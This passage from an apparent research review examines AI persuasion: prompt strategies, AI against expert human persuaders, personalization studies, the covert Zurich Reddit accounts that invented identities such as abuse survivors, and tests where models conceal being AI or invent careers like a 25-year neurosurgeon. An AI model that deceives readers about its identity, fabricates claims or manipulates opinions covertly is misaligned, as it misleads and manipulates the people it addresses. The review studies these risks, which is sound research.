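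Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, reward modeling, they used a second model to predict how persuasive each of at least 12 candidate replies would be at every turn, and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 5.93 to 8.97 points, or 51%. Among models that companies had already trained extensively, the average gain was 0.6 points. Fine-tuning models on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations produced no clear gain (0.26 points).

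Each model received one of eight prompts. The basic prompt was only an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and the other seven each described a strategy. The table shows each strategy's effect relative to the basic prompt, in points on the 100-point scale. The first column of effects gives the average over all the experiments, and the second covers only the third experiment, which used the most capable models. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in that experiment.

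| Strategy | Effect, all experiments | Effect, third experiment | Claims, third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information: facts and evidence | +2.29 | +2.81 | 21.8 |
| Free choice among the other strategies | +1.37 | +1.87 | 12.4 |
| Debate: many kinds of argument, with rebuttals | +1.26 | +1.16 | 12.8 |
| Norms: showing that others agree | +0.04 | −0.91 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | −0.02 | −0.80 | 6.9 |
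| Moral reframing: appealing to the person's values | −0.78 | −1.82 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing: listening first, arguing later | −1.53 | −3.47 | 2.4 |
| Basic prompt | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points and the basic prompt by 8.3, a difference that Hackenburg and colleagues report as a 27% gain from prompting.

**Personalization.** Giving the model facts about the participant added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalization added more than one point in any experiment.

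Hackenburg and colleagues compared the prompts and estimated that each additional factual claim was associated with a 0.3-point increase in persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect that the conditions could explain.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. In the third experiment, models with the norms prompt made almost as many claims as models with the debate prompt. Yet they persuaded less than models with the basic prompt, which made only about a third as many claims as they did. The content of the claims presumably matters too. Telling people that others agree with a policy may give them little reason to think it will work.

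Models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Fact-checkers, mostly automated, rated 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. The information prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one condition, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B it could make up evidence. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt, although the difference could be due to chance. This has some bearing on Simon Willison's suspicion that the covert Reddit accounts did well because they could fabricate, but the model made little use of the permission, and inventing a biography differs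 from inventing a statistic.

### How close the prompts came to a claimed identity

Storytelling is a less direct test of synthetic lived experience than it first seems. Although the prompt described the model's strength as "communicating authentic personal experiences", the model had to talk about someone it had recently spoken to online, not about itself. A typical result might be "I was talking to a nurse last week who told me that nobody on her ward walks out lightly."

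Like "many caregivers have shared with me" in the dementia study, that sentence describes someone else's experience. The storytelling result therefore shows that secondhand anecdotes from an AI did no better than a basic attempt to persuade. The 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.4 points, so a large average benefit is unlikely. The individual estimates ranged from −0.80 to +0.75.

The norms prompt came closer to identity adoption. Its instructions were to begin by establishing "shared community membership" with the user, which a model could do by claiming to belong ("as a fellow parent") or by only mentioning the group ("many parents in this area"). The prompt's average effect was also close to zero. Hackenburg and colleagues don't report how often models with this prompt claimed to belong to a group, and the instructions also called for local statistics and endorsements, so the result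 can't be attributed to claimed membership alone.

All seven strategy prompts also told the model to play a canvasser, so comparing the strategies can't show the role's effect. The basic prompt assigned no role, but it also lacked the detailed advice in the others, so comparing it with them can't isolate that effect either.

The consent form gave participants another reason to doubt personal claims, because it said that the study might involve a conversation with an AI. Someone who suspects that their partner is a chatbot is unlikely to believe that it has worked night shifts for ten years. Readers on r/ChangeMyView had good reason to assume that a person was writing, so a claimed identity could have had more effect there than in these experiments.

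Forum comments also differ from the experiments in format. GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a single 200-word message, about the length of a typical covert comment, and by almost three points more in conversation. In a conversation, the model can bring up new facts whenever the participant objects. A single comment gives it less opportunity to do so, so the writer's apparent identity might matter more there, though the experiments didn't compare the strategies in single messages.

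### AI against expert human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, removed some of the suspicion by not telling participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, persuaders held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

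On political opinions, the models beat ordinary crowdworkers by 8.2 points on a 100-point scale. They beat the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional fundraising canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them later spent another eight hours studying the AI, and it still beat them by 4.1 points.

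In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

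It is unknown whether the models claimed identities. The prompt in the political experiments called for information, which gives a model little reason to invent a past, and the donation prompt called for concrete facts about what a gift achieves. Hackenburg and colleagues report how many words and factual claims the persuaders used and how often they expressed certainty or doubt, but not how often they claimed an identity. Outsiders can read 24 example conversations, but the other transcripts are private under a policy of the UK AI Security Institute, which supported the study.

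Several results nevertheless suggest that invented identities don't explain the models' lead. The researchers limited some of the models to the length and speed of a debater's messages. These models made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted ones, and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants rated the restricted models 7.5 points more human-like but were persuaded 4.2 points less, so any benefit from seeming human was too small to make up for the lost information.

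The number of factual claims also predicted persuasion well across human and AI persuaders. After the researchers accounted for it, the remaining difference between humans and AI was small and could have been due to chance. Anything else that only the AI did is therefore unlikely to have made it much more persuasive.

The human persuaders could use real identities and experiences, and many probably did. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied mainly on facts. This is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison because the persuaders chose their own approach, and some may have turned to a personal story because the facts weren't working.

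Readers seem poor at noticing when a persuader makes things up. Participants' sense that the persuader had lied or invented things barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. People who miss false statements they could look up will probably also miss a false biography, which they have no way to check. But believing the biography doesn't by itself change a reader's mind.

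### Ratings and correlations

Some research on stories and conversational style seems more supportive of the idea that claiming an identity makes a text more persuasive, but most of it relies on either ratings of how persuasive a text seems or correlations in forum data.

Nabhani and colleagues describe an earlier collection, StoryARG, in which four annotators rated how effective various stories seemed as arguments. The annotators tended to find longer and first-person stories more persuasive. When Nabhani and colleagues looked at deltas instead, stories had almost no advantage. They ran a story detector on just over a million r/ChangeMyView comments from 2013 to 2015, before LLMs could have written any of them. The detector found a story in 5.06% of the comments that had earned a delta and 4.63% of the others. Of the comments with a story, 1.11% earned a delta, compared with 1.01% of those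 without one.

The forum's better debaters didn't tell stories more often than others. In threads where someone earned a delta, the winners told slightly fewer stories than the other participants. Users who had never earned a delta told stories in an average of 7.1% of their comments, compared with 6.7% for users with the highest success rates.

These figures don't directly measure identity claims. The tool detects sequences of events involving people, so it would count an anecdote about a neighbour but miss a phrase like "as a nurse" with no story attached.

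People's impressions can also differ from how much their opinions change. Jiang and colleagues had 266 people each consider one of 50 controversial topics by reading a fixed statement or debating a standard or personalized chatbot. Participants' opinions barely shifted, while the chatbots moved noticeably toward the participants' positions. Changes on either side were most likely after *participants* told personal stories. This doesn't show that a chatbot's invented life would have the same effect, because the participants were talking about their own lives.

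In the expert comparison's donation experiment, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, even though its prompt concentrated on one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the high ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A reader who changed their mind for some other reason may likewise credit the writer's apparent experience.

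In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used an LLM to label replies in the discussions of 3,051 posts for ten strategies. They then estimated how well each strategy predicted a delta, which a person awards to a reply that changed their view. Deltas are better evidence of persuasion than an annotator's guess because they come from the person whose view was at stake. But strategies were not randomly assigned to commenters, so the estimates do not by themselves show that a strategy caused the change.

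| Strategy | Coefficient | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | Yes |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | Yes |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | No |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 | No |
| Logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | Yes |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | Yes |
| Deflecting attention | −0.48 | Yes |

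The other three strategies had small negative coefficients that weren't clearly different from zero. A positive coefficient means higher odds of a delta. By itself, +0.86 would multiply the odds by about 2.4, but each strategy's effect in the model also varies with how likely a delta already seemed, so the multiplier differs between threads.

Freeborn and colleagues list shared-identity cues among the strategies they set out to study, but none of the ten categories in these results is specifically for them. Saying "I'm a parent too" might count as building rapport or as finding common ground, which belongs to the category for concessions. "As a nurse" would probably count as establishing credibility. That category also includes citing evidence and quoting sources, so its near-zero coefficient could combine identity claims that help persuade with citations that don't, or the reverse.

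The result for concessions suggests another explanation for the covert agents' success. Jaidka and Ahmed found positive alignment, which includes concessions, in 72.6% of the released comments. If conceding a point helps, the agents may have earned some deltas by being polite, and a reader of the archive could mistakenly credit those to the invented identities.

Taken at face value, the regression also contradicts the "Levers" experiments, since evidence has a negative coefficient in the regression but was the most successful strategy in the experiments. The settings differ, though, and the label for evidence covers comments that merely mention it. People may also offer more evidence when a poster is stubborn, in which case evidence would be associated with failure even if it helped.

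Such a correlation can make identity claims look persuasive even when they have no effect. Suppose that comments on lifestyle posts earn deltas 2% of the time and comments on economics posts 1% of the time, whether or not the writer claims an identity, and that 600 of 1,000 lifestyle comments contain such a claim but only 200 of 1,000 economics comments do. The 800 comments with a claim would earn 14 deltas (1.75%), and the 1,200 without one would earn 16 (1.33%). The claims would seem to raise the success rate by almost a third, even though they had no effect. This could easily happen on r/ChangeMyView, where, as Nabhani and colleagues report from earlier work, people tell more stories about lifestyle and personal decisions than about abstract subjects such as economics.

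### What the Zurich rates can't settle

The Zurich experiment did not vary identity claims, so its persuasion rates can't isolate their effect. The arm fine-tuned on the forum's own winning comments was the least persuasive, which may suggest that sounding like a member of the community is not a great advantage.

But that arm also used only one model, and fine-tuning on successful examples may be a poor way to make a model persuasive, as it was in the "Levers" experiments.

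Someone could match the 1,532 released comments with the deltas they earned and compare the comments that claim an identity with those that don't. This would show only a correlation, and the estimate would be fairly imprecise. With 657 comments in one group, 875 in the other, and around 8% of comments earning a delta overall, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of about four percentage points or more, such as 10% compared with 6%.

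### An experiment that would isolate the claim

A direct test would give people the same argument with and without a claimed identity. In a text against banning nurses' strikes, the two versions might begin as follows:

- *With the claim:* "I've been a nurse for ten years, and nobody on my ward walks out lightly."
- *Without it:* "Nurses with ten years' experience say that nobody on their wards walks out lightly."

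The two versions would differ only in their openings. Both would contain the same testimony about nurses, so a difference in their effects would have to come from who seems to be speaking. A third version without the testimony would show how much the testimony adds.

The researchers would also vary AI disclosure, telling half of the readers of each version that an AI wrote the text. This gives four groups:

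| | No disclosure | AI disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Claimed identity** | Reader can believe in the nurse | Reader knows that there is no nurse |
| **No claimed identity** | Reader sees only reported testimony | Reader knows that an AI is reporting it |

If the claim works because readers believe a nurse wrote the text, its advantage should disappear in the right-hand column, and the text may do worse than the plain version because it contains an obvious lie. If the claim works because "I" and "my ward" make the text more vivid, some of the advantage should remain.

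To detect a difference of two points on a 100-point scale, the experiment would need about 2,450 people per group. This assumes that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 5% threshold for statistical significance, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The number follows from

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 2² = 2,450,

where 1.96 corresponds to the significance threshold and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Four groups of this size make 9,800 people. Testing whether disclosure changes the effect of the claim by two points is harder, because it means comparing two differences, each with its own error. That would take twice as many people, or 19,600.

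Two points is a demanding but sensible target, since it is slightly less than what the information prompt added in the "Levers" experiments. Detecting an effect of half a point, which is close to the average for personalization, would require 16 times as many people, or 39,200 per group. Asking people for their opinions before they read the text as well as after would reduce these numbers considerably. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, for example, about 880 people per group would be enough to detect two points.

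The experiment should use many topics and several kinds of identity. Claiming to be a nurse may help in a debate about hospitals but not in one about taxes, and Kubin and colleagues' results suggest that a survivor's account would matter most where the disagreement is moral. The experiment should also record whether each reader shares the claimed identity, because nurses may be the most inclined to trust a fellow nurse but are also the best placed to notice mistakes in an invented description of a ward.

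## Whether addressing the reader's identity makes a text more persuasive

Giving a language model facts about its reader makes its messages slightly more persuasive at best. In the largest trials, the average gain was either under half a point on a 100-point scale or too small to detect. These trials provide little evidence about identity targeting, though, because in several of them the researchers told the model not to mention what it knew about the reader.

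### Knowing, tailoring and naming

Suppose a model is arguing against a ban on nurses' strikes and knows that the reader is a retired man who lives in a village. It might ignore these facts and make the same argument it would make to anyone. It might tailor the argument without mentioning who he is, by pointing out that small hospitals find it hardest to replace nurses who quit. Or it might name his group and write, "As a pensioner living in a village, you need your nearest ward to stay open."

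Most experiments compare a model that has facts about the reader with one that doesn't, so they test the effect of that knowledge together with any tailoring that doesn't mention the reader's identity. Jaidka and Ahmed instead counted references to identity in the text. Identity targeting could therefore be common on Reddit even if personalization has almost no effect in experiments.

Naming the reader's group might help even where tailoring the argument without mentioning the group doesn't, because it doesn't require a different argument for each reader. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, cite social identity theory, which predicts that a message based on someone's group membership can strengthen their identification with the group and their trust. They also cite research suggesting that people think harder about messages that seem relevant to them,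 which should help a strong argument more than a weak one.

### Messages matched to personality

Some of the early evidence for personalization came from advertising. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven studies with 1,788 participants in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone ads for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and someone "reserved and quiet". The 120 participants compared the ads in each pair and took a personality test. People who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness tended to prefer the ads written for people like them. There was no detectable effect for agreeableness.

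The results were weaker for what people would pay or donate than for how they rated the messages. In one study, participants who saw several ads were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad for each standard deviation increase in their own extraversion. In a later study, 320 people each saw only one version of an iPhone ad and one version of a political speech. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no detectable effect on how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

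In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) tested whether British participants found political ads more persuasive when the ads matched their openness to experience, a trait that includes an interest in new things. With real Facebook ads, matching raised persuasiveness ratings slightly. The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads for people high or low in openness. Matching had a smaller effect on these versions, and the effect for GPT-3 was not statistically significant (P = 0.057). The test also favored matching, because the researchers used only the ten pairs of high- and low-openness versions from each model that differed most in openness.

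Simchon and colleagues estimate that an ad matched to the reader's personality would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000 than an ad with a typical mismatch. Their simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate an ad above the midpoint of a five-point scale, whether or not their political opinions change.

Most of these comparisons were also between two tailored messages. An extravert may prefer the extraverted ad because it is good or because the introverted one is off-putting, and a generic ad might work as well as either. Matz and colleagues added generic ads in their last study and present the results as further evidence that personalization works.

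### Messages tailored to demographics and politics

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) reports a much larger experiment, which measured people's political attitudes after they read a message. GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans on one of four issues. Some participants received a generic message. Others received one tailored to between one and nine of their own attributes, such as age, ethnicity, occupation and party, or to deliberately wrong attributes. The table shows how much each kind of message raised support for the position, in percentage points, compared with a control group that read nothing.

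| Issue | Correctly tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23). The 95% interval for the effect of tailoring, calculated from the P-value, runs from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Tailoring to nine attributes did not work detectably better than tailoring to one.

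The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertising studies, objected that GPT-4 had not tailored the messages enough and that basic demographics are a poor substitute for psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that other methods might succeed but defended their choice of attributes, arguing that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and that real campaigns have and use this information.

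### Debates with GPT-4

A study of live debates is often cited as the strongest evidence for personalization, but its published results have since changed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after a roughly ten-minute debate. The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information, and estimated the change in the odds that participants would agree more with the opponent's side.

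| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81.2% figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal information. Comparing GPT-4 with and without that information isolates the effect of personalization. The odds were about 1.49 times as high with personal information (1.812 / 1.219). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant (P = 0.04) and concluded that GPT-4 with personal information strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

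In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this P-value came from a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The estimated gain is still large, so a real benefit is quite possible, but the researchers now write that they cannot conclusively establish one from this comparison.

Some later work cites the 81.2% as if it measured personalization alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and refers to a "consensus" that personalization is decisive. Every AI condition in that paper's experiment uses personalized messages, so the experiment can't test this assumption.

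### Newer trials

Most of the later evidence also points to small gains. The "Levers" experiments found that personalization added 0.43 points on average, which is within the range that Hackenburg and Margetts' results allow. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 in two experiments with 1,862 and 1,819 Americans, one on immigration and one on whether teachers' political views belong in the classroom. Some participants received a single generic message and others a message tailored to their survey answers. The AI changed attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, and tailoring gave no clear advantage. The experiments could reliably detect differences of two points or more, so they can't rule out a gain as small as that in "Levers".

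In two experiments by Caffier and colleagues, 658 and 642 participants read six short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 and human writers each produced a generic post, a post tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and a post tailored to someone else's.

In the first experiment, correct tailoring did not significantly raise donations above the generic level. In the second, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. Those averages include posts by human writers, who in the second experiment wrote tailored appeals for people like themselves. The AI posts were the same as in the first experiment. Readers rated the tailored and generic AI posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale.

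Pooling studies has not yet helped much to settle whether personalization makes a text more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies only one study in its review that explicitly used personalization, so its average result mostly describes generic messages. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts the positive results with large studies that found targeting added little beyond strong generic prompts.

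Personalization might matter more over a longer period. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI every day for five days. Some of the models had access to participants' survey answers or earlier conversations. How close participants felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalization. People who used personalized models did seek advice and share information differently, but the conversations weren't meant to change their opinions on a given issue.

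### The Zurich comparison

The Zurich experiment's Personalization arm beat its Generic arm by 1.2 percentage points (18.0% to 16.8%), according to *Can AI Change Your View?*. If the arms were equal in size, with about 159 posts each, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.180 × 0.820 + 0.168 × 0.832) / 159] = 0.0425, or 4.25 percentage points.

The 95% interval is 1.2 ± 1.96 × 4.25, or −7.1 to +9.5 points. Personalization could have made the comments considerably less persuasive or considerably more so, so the experiment does not show whether it helped.

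With arms of this size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting personalization's effect only if it raised the rate by about 13 points, from 17% to 30%. To detect a true gap of 1.2 points equally reliably, they would have needed about 15,600 posts per arm, which would have taken more than 30 years to collect at their rate of roughly 40 usable posts per arm each month.

Even a precise estimate would show only the effect of giving the model a profile, not the effect of naming the poster's group in the comment.

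### Mistaken profiles

A model's argument may be less persuasive when it is tailored to the wrong person than when it isn't tailored at all. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, wrongly tailored messages were about half as persuasive as generic ones, a statistically significant difference. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, people also rated wrongly tailored AI posts as less persuasive than generic ones (4.55 versus 4.94). Wrong tailoring didn't clearly lower the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because GPT-4.5 tailored its posts more obviously than the human writers did.

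The Zurich researchers inferred each profile from the poster's past comments, and *Can AI Change Your View?* does not report how often the inferences were right. Even with 90% accuracy on each of five attributes, 41% of the profiles would contain at least one mistake if the errors were independent (1 − 0.9⁵). The option to answer "unknown" would have prevented some mistakes but also left the writing model with less information.

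The reactions to GPT-4.5's posts give a rough idea of how accurate a profile needs to be. Caffier and colleagues scored a "like" as 1, a neutral response as 0 and a "dislike" as −1. In the second experiment, the AI posts averaged 0.68 when correctly tailored, 0.65 when generic and 0.46 when wrongly tailored. Compared with generic posts, correct tailoring raised the average by 0.03 and wrong tailoring lowered it by 0.19. At those values, tailoring would lower the average score overall if more than about 14% of the profiles were wrong (0.03 / 0.22).

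The true threshold is uncertain because the gain of 0.03 could be due to chance. The false profiles were also unusually inaccurate. A young, left-wing, non-religious woman would see a post written for an older, right-wing, religious man, whereas a profile inferred from someone's comments might be wrong only about their age.

### Stereotyped appeals

A correct profile can still produce a poor message if the model has a crude idea of the group. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest this as one explanation for their results, though they did not test it. GPT-4 may have treated groups such as Democrats as more uniform than they are, as models did in Wang and colleagues' study, and then written appeals that actual members found stereotyped.

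More detail about the reader doesn't necessarily help. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a fuller personality profile, it tended to add an appeal for each trait instead of combining them into a coherent message, so they gave it only each person's most distinctive trait.

In the same researchers' climate speeches, ChatGPT changed the values and examples for different readers but kept much of the structure. It wrote one speech for people who value loyalty and another for people who value fairness. The loyalty speech includes a question about whether readers feel loyal to their community and country, and describes rising seas that threaten coastal towns. The fairness speech includes a question about a just world and mentions low-income communities and people of color. Both recommend renewable or resilient infrastructure and present climate action as a chance to "lead by example".

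Argyle and colleagues found a similar pattern across thousands of messages. They converted each text into 1,024 numbers representing its meaning and plotted the results. The generic and tailored messages formed separate clusters, but when they did the same with one-sentence summaries of the main arguments, the clusters overlapped strongly. Tailoring had changed how GPT-4 presented its case more than the case itself, which may explain why tailoring added so little.

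Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4's writing style in the debates was very similar with and without personal information. They suspect that it used the information to choose which issues to raise.

### Readers who notice

Readers may also resent being categorized. Hackenburg and Margetts cite surveys in which voters disapprove of microtargeting, and earlier experiments in which people judged a message less favorably once they realized it targeted them. Simchon and colleagues cite research in which ads lost much of their effect when people learned that advertisers had used their data in ways they found unacceptable.

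A message can succeed despite disapproval. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the ads for particular personalities, and this did not detectably change the advantage of matching ads. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads in three studies and found that the warnings did not remove the benefit of targeting. But both sets of results concern personality, and people may react more strongly to a message that relies on their race or a past trauma.

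A comment that names the reader's group makes it obvious that the comment is targeted. To avoid this, Hackenburg and Margetts instructed GPT-4 not to mention the participant's details or make the tailoring obvious. Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a similar rule about personality traits in their last study. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first, which would have discouraged phrases like "as a parent, you". Caffier and colleagues did not forbid naming the group, but they did not compare posts that named it with posts that didn't.

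A direct test would keep the tailored argument the same and vary only whether the text names the reader's group. In the example of the retired villager, both versions would argue that small hospitals struggle to replace nurses, but only one would call him a pensioner. Researchers should also send the version that mentions pensioners to people who aren't pensioners. A correct description might make readers feel understood or watched, while a wrong one gives them an immediate reason to doubt the writer.

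## Whether telling readers it is an AI solves the problem

Telling readers that an AI wrote a text, whether in a label or in answer to a question, would correct the belief that a person is writing, which every covert agent relies on. But most experiments suggest that disclosure does little to make a text less persuasive, and a label doesn't stop a model from claiming to be a nurse.

### What readers can tell unaided

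Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that readers take first-person pronouns and family topics as evidence that a person wrote a text, although a language model can easily produce both. A false identity such as "As a nurse and a mother of two, I know what a strike does to a ward" therefore makes the comment look human, as well as giving the writer credibility on the subject of hospitals.

In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing tests, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Models passed as human more often when told to adopt a humanlike persona. *REALITYTEST* (2026), a study from the British institute AISI, cites their work as evidence that readers can't distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. It also cites an experiment in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time.

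AISI's researchers asked 503 British adults whether they had ever been unsure if they were dealing with a person or an AI, and 62.6% said they had. Most of the situations they described involved businesses, especially customer service, and few involved fraud or impersonation. But people can only report the times when they became suspicious, so a survey like this misses every AI agent that fooled them completely.

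In some settings, almost everyone recognizes an AI without being told. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot. Afterwards, 98% to 99% knew it was a chatbot, even in the group that saw no label, probably because its replies were polished and full of facts. Readers have less reason to suspect an AI comment on r/ChangeMyView, because it appears among human comments and under an ordinary username.

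### Asking the writer

A reader who is unsure whether they are dealing with an AI can ask. AISI's researchers gave 784 people in 49 countries short scenarios, such as a customer service chat or a conversation on a dating site, and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages, and the researchers sorted the replies by strategy.

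| Strategy | Share of replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 30.9% | "Are you human or an AI chatbot?" |
| Asking about the writer's life | 18.0% | "Are you married?" |
| Testing an ability | 10.7% | "Can we video call?" |
| Exploiting a known AI weakness | 3.2% | Telling it to drop its instructions and give a pancake recipe |
| No explicit test | 37.3% | Looking for confirmation elsewhere, or ending the conversation |

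The participants knew their task was to find out, so people probably ask directly less often than this in everyday life. But some of the replies in the last row came from people who misread the task and wrote, for example, that they would ask if it was an AI.

Asking about the writer's life is a poor way to detect a model that has adopted an identity. If the model has claimed to be a nurse with two children, it can answer "Are you married?" in character, and the answer will make it seem more human.

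People were least likely to ask directly whether they were talking to an AI in the scenarios that involved deception, such as scams and fake dating profiles. Someone who asks a match on a dating site whether they are a bot risks insulting a real person. The same risk would discourage a forum user from questioning a stranger who has just described being abused, as one of the covert Reddit accounts did.

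The researchers gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion, with no instruction about disclosure, and then asked them the direct questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 the highest. GPT-5.1 disclosed in 86% of its answers, and GPT-4o, one of the models in the Zurich experiment, in 13%. The researchers counted only unambiguous statements as disclosure, so the remaining answers include evasions as well as claims to be human.

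The wording of the question explained more of the variation in answers (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Claude Haiku 4.5 answered some direct questions clearly less than half the time. Language made little difference. A model was less likely to disclose that it was an AI in the deception scenarios than in customer service, although its instructions did not mention disclosure.

If 31% of people who want to find out whether they are talking to an AI ask directly, and the model discloses that it is one 92% of the time, about 28% of them will ask and get a clear answer. If the model discloses this only 8% of the time, the figure is about 2%. Other questions may also lead a model to disclose that it is an AI, so the true shares could be higher.

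An operator can lower these disclosure rates with a single instruction. When the three text models and three speech models that disclosed most often were told to conceal that they were AI, disclosure fell below 30% in all six. Long conversations had no consistent effect on disclosure, and the same model could become more open in one scenario and less open in another.

On r/ChangeMyView, a direct question would rarely have received any answer, because the covert agents almost always left only one comment per thread.

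### Models in professional roles

Models may also leave out that they are AI when nobody has told them to hide it. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested 16 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Diep gave each model six prompts, four that assigned it a professional persona and two that were neutral. Diep held 50 conversations per model and prompt and asked the same four questions in each, starting with how the model had acquired its knowledge. This produced 19,200 responses. Another LLM judged whether each response acknowledged that the writer was an AI.

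| Prompt | Responses that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| AI assistant | 99.9% |
| No persona | 99.8% |
| Financial advisor | 60.1% |
| Small business owner | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 24.0% |

The four professional personas averaged 36.2%. The gap between professions was already present after the first question, when the models acknowledged being an AI in 35.4% of responses as a financial advisor but only 3.8% as a neurosurgeon.

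None of the four questions was "Are you an AI?", so a model could avoid mentioning that it was one without giving a false answer. Some models went further and invented a career. One response in the neurosurgeon role described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years.

Diep's prompts encouraged this. The neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned surgeon with 25 years of experience at top medical centers, while the financial advisor prompt mentioned only that the advisor had helped hundreds of clients. Diep used one wording per profession, so the difference between the two may come from the grander biography rather than the profession. The biographies may also explain why these models disclosed that they were AI less often than those of Lu and colleagues, which typically still said they were language models when playing a lawyer or a debugger.

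Larger models weren't reliably more likely to disclose that they were AI. The 16 models had between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, and the correlation between size and disclosure was weak and could easily be due to chance (0.24, P = 0.37). Among the models with 10 to 30 billion parameters, average disclosure rates in the professional roles varied by 57 percentage points. An operator who wants a model that discloses it is an AI therefore has to test it in the intended role rather than just choose a larger one.

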